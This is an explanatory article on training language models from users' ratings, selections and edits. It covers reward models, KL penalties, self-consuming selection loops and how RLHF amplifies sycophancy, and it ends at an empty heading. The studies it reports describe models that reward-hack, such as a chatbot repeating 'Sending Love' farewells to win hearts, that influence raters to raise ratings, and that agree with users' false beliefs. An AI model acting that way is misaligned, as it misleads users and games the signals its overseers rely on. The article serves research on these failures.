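# Training AI models on their users' feedback and edits: effects on behaviour and on the record of who wrote what

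## How users' reactions and edits become training data

Training on user feedback means using what people do with a language model's replies as data to train the next version. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it further to make it useful as an assistant, a stage called post-training. Companies originally got most of the human data for post-training by paying people to write or judge replies. Users of a finished product supply similar data by using it. Their feedback can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit, such as copying a reply, editing it or complaining about it in the next message.

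Suppose a user asks a writing assistant for an email telling a client that a delivery will arrive a week late, and the model drafts eight sentences. The user corrects the date in one sentence, cuts most of an apology in another, clicks thumbs-up and sends the email. The log now holds the request, the draft, the version sent and the click. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study assistants of this kind in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They write each record as a triple (x, y, y′), where x is the context, y is the model's draft and y′ is the user's version. The context can include the surrounding document and the user's calendar. If the user changes nothing, y′ equals y.

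The company gathers many such records, filters them and converts them into the format the training method requires. It then trains a new version of the model on them, tests it and releases it. The next user who asks for an email gets a draft from that version.

### From a log to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of work: supervised fine-tuning comes first, then reinforcement learning.

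Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The developer pairs a request with a good response and adjusts the model to make that response more probable. OpenAI uses ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so machine-written text can enter the training data at this stage, before any user has given feedback.

For many requests nobody can write down the ideal response, but people can still pick the better of two. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as a core reason why the approach works so well. Preference data are records of such choices, each with a request, a chosen response and a rejected one. The chosen response was only judged better than the other, so both can be wrong.

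People cannot compare every reply that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model reads a request and a response and outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Suppose the edited email scores 1.5 and the draft 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people would choose the edited email about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same answer, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. The loss is 0.31 if the user chose the edited email and 1.31 if the user chose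 the draft, in which case the correction is larger. The formula does not take accuracy into account, so if people reliably choose a flattering response over a correct one, a well-trained reward model will score the flattering one higher.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With no restraint this process would move towards whatever text scores highest, including text that the reward model scores wrongly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

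total reward = score − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models spread probability over possible texts, and it is zero when they behave identically. λ sets how heavily the difference counts. Developers estimate the divergence from the new model's own responses by comparing the probability each model gives to the same text. If training has made a reply ten times as probable as before, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, and with λ at 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 points. The penalty is therefore largest for text that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

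The penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to that of a starting model, whether that behaviour was good or bad. The starting model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, but Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If a company resets the starting point with each new release, the penalty limits how much the model changes from one release to the next, but not how much it changes over many releases.

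Even with a penalty, training can end in reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether users of its chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Optimising the chatbot too strongly for predicted hearts made it keep closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model's predictions may have been accurate even though the farewells did not improve the answers. Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable, because the reward is only a learned approximation of what people want.

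### Three routes back into training

Developers can feed the delivery email back into training by using the user's reaction to it as a reward, by training the model to imitate it if it was selected, or by using the original and the user's edited version as an edit pair.

A thumbs-up rates a single response, so the Bradley–Terry formula, which models choices between two responses, does not fit directly. Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier on a million replies, labelled 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. Because hearts are rare in real traffic, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad. Some products also collect comparisons.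 ChatGPT occasionally asks users to choose between two responses, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) treats those choices as ordinary preference data.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down click records one bit about an entire response, but not the user's reason for clicking. The user in the example clicked thumbs-up after fixing a wrong date. If the company attaches that click to the unedited draft, training rewards the wrong date along with the rest of the text. OpenAI used thumbs data from ChatGPT as a reward in its April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days.

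Treating a kept response as an example to imitate preserves every word of it. In a similar method called rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each request, a reward model scores them, and developers use the best for supervised fine-tuning. The training data then leaves out the rejected responses and how far the best ones outscored them. Lambert works through a case with five requests and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to every request includes one that scored 0.6 and excludes one that scored 0.7, because the latter was competing with a response that scored 0.9. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall drops one request from the data entirely. Either way, all the selected responses count equally as good examples. Users' selections are even less clear as a sign of quality, since a person may keep a reply because it is excellent or because they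 are short of time.

Edit pairs hold the most information, but how much of it is kept depends on how the company uses them. The company can fine-tune the model to write the user's version. The new model then learns from the right date and the shorter apology, but also from six sentences that the old model wrote and the user left alone. Once the draft is discarded, there is no record of who wrote which sentence. Misra and colleagues also warn that users may improve a draft only partially, so a model trained to imitate the edited text will also learn the faults they didn't fix.

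The same pair can serve as a preference, with the edited version as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. This requires only that the edit improved the draft. The contrast between the two texts is kept, but a single label covers both changes, so it does not show whether the user cared more about the date or the apology. In an ordinary preference pair, the model writes both responses. Here a person produced one by editing the other, and Misra and colleagues find that this difference affects both the theory and the results.

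Researchers also score an edit by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text, with a higher score meaning a worse draft. Like a click, the score records the user's reaction. It is more finely graded than a click, but it doesn't measure how the meaning changed. Correcting a date takes one or two substitutions, while cutting an apology takes many deletions, so the apology counts as a much worse fault than the wrong date.

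A user's complaint can also produce a preference pair. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its reply in light of the user's next message and treated the rewrite as the preferred version. The model wrote both versions, and the user contributed only the complaint.

### Users compared with paid annotators

Chatbots have learned from their users for years. Cleverbot, online since 2008, answers by searching saved conversations for what people once typed in response to similar words. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its Twitter bot Tay after 16 hours because users had led it to post offensive messages. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that imitated its users when a conversation seemed to go well and asked them for feedback when it did not. Xu, Ju and colleagues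 (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, retrained Meta's BlenderBot 3 on its public conversations and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Cost explains much of the present interest in user feedback. Lambert writes that a smaller contract for annotators' preference data is worth about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, and that the buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is free to the provider and could allow continuous training. It also fits the commercial aim of keeping users satisfied. Users' requests are real, and somewhat more varied than those in annotated datasets. Jin and colleagues scored the average difference between requests at 0.865 for WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, against 0.751 and 0.848 for two datasets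 with annotators' judgements.

Most users never rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. They found some 200 ratings in about 36,000 turns of conversation, and attribute the low number to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. They then had a language model judge the tone of each follow-up message as a sign of how the developer felt about the previous answer. This produced over 13 times as many signals, most of them negative.

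| Signal | Where | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Heart on a reply | Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | about 0.1% of the model's messages |
| Thumbs up or down | Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | 0.6% of turns |
| Thumbs up or down | BlenderBot 3 (Xu and colleagues) | about 4% of the bot's messages |
| Positive or negative tone in the next message | Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | about 8% of turns |
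| Renewed attempt with feedback | WildChat (Jin and colleagues) | 26.5% of users' messages |

The WildChat figure is an overestimate because it includes people who were only clarifying their own request. Implicit signals are still more common than explicit feedback, and researchers keep finding new ones. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze while 59 people read replies, and used these signals to raise a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The readers were paid online workers, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary users.

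Even plentiful signals can be hard to interpret, especially when the user does nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a recorded copy as requiring two hidden conditions: the user liked the response, and the user was in a situation where people act on that. If either is missing, the log contains no copy. People copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, even if they enjoyed it. A developer who counts every uncopied reply as a failure will train the reward model to score conversation too low. Something similar happened with Meta's heart reactions. Users rarely react warmly to a refusal, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

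Annotators work under written guidelines, and an employer can test them with questions whose answers it knows. Cai and Li explain that these methods fail with users because the platform does not control what users ask and cannot make them repeat a judgement. Their remedy starts from a simple model of attention, in which a user picks response A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). Here p is the share of all people who would prefer A, and η runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who judges with full care. If p is 0.8 and η is 0.5, the user picks A 65% of the time. The company can estimate each user's η by drawing the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and then exclude careless users. This does much less about attentive users who share a taste for flattery, because p measures only how popular a response is.

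Users' feedback on the chatbot BlenderBot 3 was noisy. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the bot's messages independently. The crowdworkers rated 90% of the messages that users had liked as good, against 82.5% of those with no reaction, so a thumbs-up carried a little information. But they also approved of 53% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. Around 30% of participants had held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages.

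Users' stake in an answer can make their feedback more reliable, but it may also make the model more sycophantic. Annotators judge for pay, often on topics outside their knowledge. The sender of the delivery email needed it to be right and knew the correct date, which is why Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality. However, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, since separating the two roles might help to avoid sycophancy. User feedback does not allow this separation, because users always judge answers to their own questions.

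### How on-policy data close the loop

On-policy data are responses from the model being trained or, in the looser sense common in this field, from a recent version of it. Developers want such data because models tend to make different mistakes, and judgements of another model's mistakes are less useful for correcting this one's. Lambert calls on-policy data particularly important for effective training. User feedback is on-policy almost by definition, since people can react only to the version they are using.

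This also makes the process circular. Williams and colleagues study a procedure in which the developer collects users' conversations with the latest model and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, trains a new model on them, and repeats. Recommender systems already work this way, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor has run the cycle in about five hours. The model's current behaviour determines which replies users can judge, whereas a fixed set of human-written answers stays the same whatever the model does. If the model stops producing blunt replies, nobody can give one a thumbs-up, and bluntness can return only through an edit, an explicit request or data from elsewhere. The six unedited sentences in the delivery email make similar sentences more likely in the next draft, where another busy user may also leave them unchanged.

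Users can change as well as the model. Reinforcement learning favours any reply that raises the rating, and Williams and colleagues stress that a model can raise a rating by influencing the person who gives it. A log of clicks would not show whether the replies had improved or the users had come to expect less.

Developers can weaken the feedback loop with reference data, meaning training data from outside the loop. OpenAI did a version of this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert recounts that after performance on standard language tests slipped, OpenAI added a term to the reinforcement-learning objective that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary documents well.

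## Mathematical models of retraining on what users select

If a company trains each new model only on the outputs that people picked from the previous one, even a slight preference compounds from round to round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average reward then rises every round, the differences in reward between outputs shrink towards zero, and in the limit the model produces only the outputs that people like best. Adding reference data at every round stops the process short of that point.

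The motivating case was image generation. Midjourney shows four versions of a picture for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures went into JourneyDB, a public dataset that developers can use to train new models. The mathematics applies equally to a chatbot that offers two replies, because nothing in it is specific to pictures.

### The update rule

In each round the current model draws K outputs independently and a user picks one. The chance of picking a particular output is e^r for that output divided by the sum of e^r over all K, where r is the reward, a number for how much people like the output. This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two options to K. The developer then trains the next model on the picked outputs mixed with reference data. If training reproduces the mixture exactly, the next model produces an output x with probability

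p_next(x) = a × p_ref(x) + (1 − a) × p_now(x) × H(x)

Here a is the share of reference data in the mixture and p_ref(x) is how often x occurs in the reference data. The term a × p_ref(x) stays the same in every round, whatever users choose. In the other term, p_now(x) is how often the current model produces x, and H(x) is a selection factor:

H(x) = average of K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals)

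The average covers the other outputs that x might be compared with. H is above 1 for outputs that people pick more often than chance and below 1 for outputs they pick less often. It cannot exceed K, because people can at most pick an output every time it is shown. With two options, an output can therefore at most double its share in one round.

Since H multiplies the probability the model already gives each output, selection alone cannot bring back an output that the model has stopped producing. Users' edits could, but none of the mathematical models in this line of work includes them.

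### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and the rest are candid. Users see two replies at a time. When one is flattering and the other candid, they pick the flattering one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. Call the flattering share p. Both replies are flattering with probability p², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). Without reference data, the next model's share is therefore

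p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1 × p(1 − p)

If the share starts at 20%, the first round adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points, bringing it to 21.6%. Growth is fastest near 50%, at 2.5 points a round, and slows as candid replies become rare. The share passes 50% in round 15 and 80% in round 28. A company that compared each release only with the previous one would never see a change of more than 2.5 points.

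The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and the general result also involves a variance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. The average therefore keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. If the starting model gives some probability to the best-liked outputs, the process converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. This preserves variety among the best-liked outputs but eliminates all others, including those that people liked almost as much.

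Offering more options speeds this up. As K grows without limit, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^0.2, about 1.22, and the share passes 80% after 14 rounds instead of 28. In the same limit, t rounds of picking and retraining produce exactly the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one reinforcement learning run with a weight of 0.1, and each further round lowers the weight. The company gets this result without building a reward model or choosing a penalty.

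### How much reference data holds the process back

Now suppose that each round's training data also include some reference data, 20% of which is flattering in every round. The share of flattering replies then settles at the level where the reference data lower it as much as users' selection raises it.

| Reference data in each round | Flattering share in the long run |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
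| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 21.7% |

Even a small amount of reference data prevents flattering replies from taking over completely. But if users pick the flattering reply 55% of the time, its share still doubles with 10% reference data. The strength of the preference matters as much as the amount of reference data, so no fixed percentage is always enough. If users picked the flattering reply 70% of the time, the same 10% would leave its share at about 79%.

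The general guarantees require a much larger share of reference data. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data only when the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of options users see. That is more than half for two options and more than three-quarters for four. With two options and two-thirds reference data, no output can become more than twice as common as it is in the reference data.

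Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that above the same threshold the process also settles at a single point, even when raters are noisy and disagree with one another. With two options and 60% reference data, the distance to that point shrinks by at least a fifth each round. Whether the process always settles below the threshold is an open question. The guarantee does not cover the 10% and 50% rows in the table, because it requires more than half the data to be reference data. Direct calculation shows that the process still settles in both cases, because the example has only two kinds of reply.

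Zhao and colleagues also show that, without reference data, a tiny change in users' preferences can completely change the outcome. If users pick the flattering reply 50.5% of the time, the chatbot ends up entirely flattering, but at 49.5% it ends up entirely candid. When half of each round's data comes from the reference set, the same two preferences lead to flattering replies 20.2% and 19.8% of the time. Reference data therefore protect the company against small errors in measuring what its users want, as well as preventing one kind of reply from taking over.

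### Why this is not model collapse

Model collapse happens when developers repeatedly train models on unselected output from earlier models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) credit Shumailov and colleagues with showing in 2024 that such training makes the rare parts of the data disappear irreversibly. Accumulated error can cause this loss without any preference among replies, because each model learns from a finite sample. A kind of reply that makes up one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and if it doesn't appear, the next model cannot learn it.

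The selection models leave this error out because they assume unlimited data and perfect training. In these models, only users' choices change the mix of outputs, so if users in the worked example chose at random, the flattering share would stay at 20%.

Selection also changes the effect of reference data. Ferbach and colleagues show that, without selection, a model retrained on a mix of real reference data and its own output returns to the best available fit to the reference data, provided it starts nearby and can fit the data closely enough. With selection, the model does not stay at the proportions found in the reference data. In the worked example it settles at 42%, although the reference data stay at 20%.

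The symptoms also differ. Collapse degrades the output, whereas selection narrows the range of outputs while raising the ratings that a company is likely to monitor. Both can happen in the same loop, because real training involves finite samples and imperfect fitting as well as users' choices.

### When users' tastes follow the model

So far users have wanted the same thing in every round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let their tastes move towards what the model gives them. They describe each output by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and users' tastes by a list of weights on those features. An output earns a high reward if its features match the weights. After each round the weights change:

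new tastes = (1 − β) × old tastes + β × average features of the new model's output

β sets how fast tastes adapt. Without reference data, any output can now be the end of the process, with a model that produces only that output and users who want only that output. Which end state the process reaches depends on where it started. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in" and describe it as the eventual dominance of whatever had an early advantage. Their proof covers a narrower case. The output must already make up more than half of what the model produces, and users' tastes must already be close to it.

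A small change to the worked example shows how lock-in arises. Suppose users come to favour whichever kind of reply is more common, again by 55 to 45. Without reference data, a chatbot that starts at 60% flattering ends at 100%, while one that starts at 40% ends at zero. With 1% reference data, the two chatbots end at about 92% and 2%, so the starting point still determines the outcome. With 10%, both end at 11%, because the reference data brings the first chatbot below half, after which users favour replies that don't flatter.

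Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always produces a single end state like this one. However, their condition is for the worst case. At the strength of preference in their experiments, it would require users' picks to make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how much reference data a company would need.

Their experiments used far less reference data, and the generator's output still settled. They used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and simulated users who liked aeroplanes. After 20 rounds without reference data, aeroplanes had risen from about 10% of the output to over 95%. When the simulated users started out liking cats, the generator shifted towards cats instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each round's data, both runs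 stayed close to an even mix of classes.

These runs are better evidence about selection than about changing tastes, because β was 0.01 and users' original tastes still carried 82% of the weight after 20 rounds. With β raised to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because tastes first moved towards the varied output of the early rounds. Faster adaptation can therefore delay lock-in if the model starts out diverse. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether real users adapt in this way at all.

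The make-up of the reference data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the output while users favoured aeroplanes. When an even mix of all ten classes made up half of the training data, those four classes ended up at only 5.9% to 7.7%. A reference set weighted heavily towards the four kept them at 8.4% to 11.3% while making up only a third of the training data. The weighted set cost slightly more in total, under the researchers' assumption that rare classes are more expensive to collect.

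### Several models training on each other's outputs

Text from one company's chatbot can end up in another company's training data. Zhang and colleagues show that when two models train on each other's output, training on more of what users pick can fail to serve those users' preferences better, whereas in the single-model theory it always does. They define a model's alignment as the average reward it receives from its own users, and study how alignment changes as the share of human-picked data grows.

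They give an algebraic example in which a caption writer and an image generator train on each other's output. Users' picks push the captions in a direction that users like, but at the point where neither model changes any more, a larger share of picks makes the captions worse. Repeated retraining would not reach that point, because each round multiplies one kind of deviation from it by about 1.6. But the reversal doesn't depend on this instability. Suppose users' picks make captions one unit more accurate but two units shorter, and each unit of lost length leads the image generator to send back material that makes captions 0.9 units less accurate. This system settles, with captions 0.8 units less accurate than they would have been without picks (1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8).

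The researchers also tested the idea on two image generators, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and the other with simulated users who preferred cool ones. Half of each generator's training data was real images and half was generated images that users had picked. The researchers then added more picked images to the warm generator's data, raising their share to 60%. This made its users happier when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool generator, but less happy in a setting where it depended more heavily on the cool generator.

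This second outcome makes sense because much of the added data now came from the generator whose users wanted the opposite. A company therefore cannot treat all human-picked data as evidence of what its own users want, since other people with other aims may have picked it.

Another problem is that a company can miss the effects of retraining if it tests a model only on its usual task. In a test with two small language models, one summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on material from the other's task. Each model's score on its own task barely changed, but its score on the other model's inputs improved.

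### Malicious selection

Some people may pick outputs in order to damage a model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, represent this by adding malicious users who choose outputs by their own reward. Genuine users' average reward still rises if the two groups' rewards are positively correlated, but may fall if they are negatively correlated.

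The share of malicious users needed to overturn a preference depends on how strong the preference is among genuine users. Suppose genuine users pick the better of two replies 55% of the time and malicious users always pick the worse one. A malicious share of about 9% then cancels the genuine preference, and a larger share reverses it. If genuine users picked the better reply 70% of the time, cancelling the preference would take about 29%. Weak preferences are the easiest to overturn, and they are likely to be common when both replies are acceptable.

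Reference data help only partly, because they pull the model towards the mix in the real data rather than towards what users want. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Wei and Zhang simulated users who ranked the ten classes, then reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. With the preferences intact, the generator moved towards the users' favourite class. When the reversals were chosen to do the most harm, it moved towards the classes users liked least. Reversing the same number at random did less damage, although results varied considerably between runs. Adding real photographs to the harmful data brought the output closer to the real mix of classes but did not restore the users' favourites.

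A company could try to filter out suspicious choices, but Wei and Zhang warn that this may also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups, whose choices look unusual.

### Which conclusions survive more realistic assumptions

One objection is that these models are too simple to describe a real product. They assume that the company retrains fully in every round, that one reward function describes what users want, and that the reference data come from outside the loop. Relaxing each assumption affects different conclusions.

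Full retraining mainly affects how fast the flattering share grows. If each round moved the chatbot only a tenth of the way towards the picked replies, the share would take about 280 rounds to reach 80%, instead of 28. At one round every five hours, the pace reported by the company behind Cursor, 28 rounds take less than six days, but such a short update may move the model only slightly. At one release every three months, 28 rounds take seven years, and users' preferences may well have changed by then.

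The update rule leaves out the KL penalty, which companies also use to keep a model close to its starting model during training. If the starting model stays the same in every round of retraining, the penalty acts much like reference data, because it always pulls towards the same model.

Real training is also less exact than the theory assumes, and in tests the theory predicted the direction of change better than the exact levels. Wei and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news items in four topics. With simulated users who liked sport and no reference data, sport exceeded 90% of the output by round 10, as the theory would predict. But GPT-2 did not produce an even mix of topics even when trained only on an even mix of real news, and the shares fluctuated from round to round. In a second type of image generator, aeroplanes reached only about 59%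 after 10 rounds, and the pictures became blurred as training errors accumulated, so lock-in occurred together with the degradation typical of collapse.

A single reward function conceals disagreement among users. The 55% in the worked example could describe a population in which everyone slightly prefers flattery, or one in which 60% of users pick the flattering reply three times out of four and the other 40% pick it once in four. The update rule gives the same result for both. Without reference data, the 40% in the second population end up with a chatbot that never gives them what they want. Zhao and colleagues allow for such differences between raters, but their convergence results still concern one model serving everybody. A company that trained separate models for different groups would avoid this particular result.

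Selecting for a reward can also spread a trait that people are indifferent to, because the trait tends to accompany what they like. In one CIFAR-10 test, Ferbach and colleagues kept the images that an automatic classifier recognised most confidently. The rule did not specify any class, but the mix of classes became steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

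The stabilising effect of reference data depends most on the assumption that the data come from outside the loop. Suppose half of each round's data is labelled as reference data but is recent, unselected output from the chatbot. That half then contains the chatbot's current share of flattery instead of a constant 20%. The growth term falls from 0.1 × p(1 − p) to 0.05 × p(1 − p), so the flattering share rises half as fast but continues towards 100% instead of settling at 21.7%. Companies may find this hard to rule out because it is difficult to know how much of a dataset people wrote. Outside data may also be of the wrong kind. The ordinary documents that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's training were not replies to users, so they would restrain flattery less directly than the reference data in these models.

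All of these experiments used a formula in place of real users. They therefore show that neural networks roughly follow the equations when selection is consistent, but they cannot show how real people select. The trend in the worked example would reverse if users picked the candid reply 55% of the time, so the example's relevance to sycophancy depends on which reply people prefer and by how much.

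## What human ratings reward

Given two replies, people chose the one that agreed more with the user about 59% of the time in two large datasets of human choices and 52% of the time in a third. The 55% preference for flattery in the worked example above is therefore realistic for agreement in general. But users are often right, so much of this agreement is deserved. Results vary more on how often people reward agreement with a user who is wrong.

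### When agreement is a fault

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation when the facts or the situation call for correction. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) call it "inappropriate agreement". Agreeing with a claim is a fault if the claim is wrong or unsupported, or if the reply treats it as settled when informed people dispute it.

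In one of their test cases, a landlord ignored black mould for six months while a tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant now plans to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings with fake reviews. A reply can reasonably call the anger understandable, but it is sycophantic if it also encourages the plan, because fake reviews are dishonest however badly the landlord behaved.

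In another case, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" is sycophantic, even though it never states that vaccines cause autism, because it does not correct the user's false premise. A good reply first explains that vaccines do not cause autism.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define sycophancy more broadly, as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Their definition covers reassurance, hedged advice and uncritical acceptance of how the user frames a problem. It lets researchers study personal advice, where there is often no fact to check, but it can also count ordinary kindness as a fault. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, illustrates this problem with replies designed to score as low as possible on three of Cheng and colleagues' measures. The replies passed as free of sycophancy, but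 most failed a check on whether they validated the user to the right degree.

Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest coping with a situation instead of changing it. In these data, people rewarded a gentle manner, with no clear sign that they rewarded uncritical advice.

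### The common account

Many researchers trace sycophancy to human feedback. They argue that people prefer replies that agree with them, reward models learn this preference, and reinforcement learning then makes agreement more common. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the paper usually cited for this account, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of each step.

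"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features. It got 71.3% of unseen choices right, about as many as a far larger reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. It made a reply more likely to be chosen when the other features were equal, as did truthfulness, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

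Researchers tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and were judging replies to somebody else's mistaken belief.

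The evidence that training amplifies sycophancy was mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's comments on arguments moved closer to what users had said they liked, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, those mistakes became less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

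If raters sometimes fail to notice that an agreeable reply is wrong, a reward model trained on their choices will give high scores to some replies that are convincing and false, even if the raters prefer truth to flattery. Reinforcement learning will then make such replies more common. Better models could make this worse, because they write more convincing text.

### How training enlarges a small bias

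Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with false beliefs. Take a request that contains such a belief, and divide the model's possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ, their result amounts to this:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(r/λ) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(r/λ) over correcting replies)

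Here r is the reward, and both averages are over replies from the starting model. The same difference in reward has more effect when λ is smaller.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and raters pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time, which again means a reward gap of 0.2. If every agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher than every correction, training with λ at 1 raises the share of agreeing replies only to 23%. With λ at 0.1 the share reaches 65%, and with λ at 0.05 it reaches 93%. Each increase comes from a single training run, before the repeated rounds of selection described in the previous section.

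The bias toward agreement can persist even when raters care far more about another quality, such as clarity. If agreeing and correcting replies are equally clear, clarity multiplies both averages by the same amount and cancels out. A preference for truth counteracts the bias, because corrections are truer than agreement with a false belief. The result therefore depends on raters' net preference when the user is wrong. It also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agrees with a particular falsehood only once in 1,000 replies, training with λ at 0.1 raises the rate but leaves it below 1%.

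The average reward can be a misleading guide to what training will do. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. The average reward of agreeing replies is then slightly below that of corrections, and very light training would make agreement slightly rarer. But with λ at 1, the odds of agreement rise by about 35%, because training removes the terrible replies and favours the rest.

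Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a wrong guess or an unfounded doubt from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several replies from a language model. Agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others, which were the majority. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and exact optimisation, so it is more reliable for the direction of change than for its size.

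Researchers have conjectured that ratings will be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people who hold a misconception tend to favour replies that share it. They did not test this in their study. If they are right, the bias is a particular problem for user feedback, where the writer of the prompt is always the judge.

The proposed remedy is to subtract just enough reward from replies that agree with false beliefs to keep such agreement at its starting level. In the example above, that deduction is 0.2. The company would need to detect such agreement reliably during training, which is difficult because agreement is often only implied.

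### What people chose in three datasets

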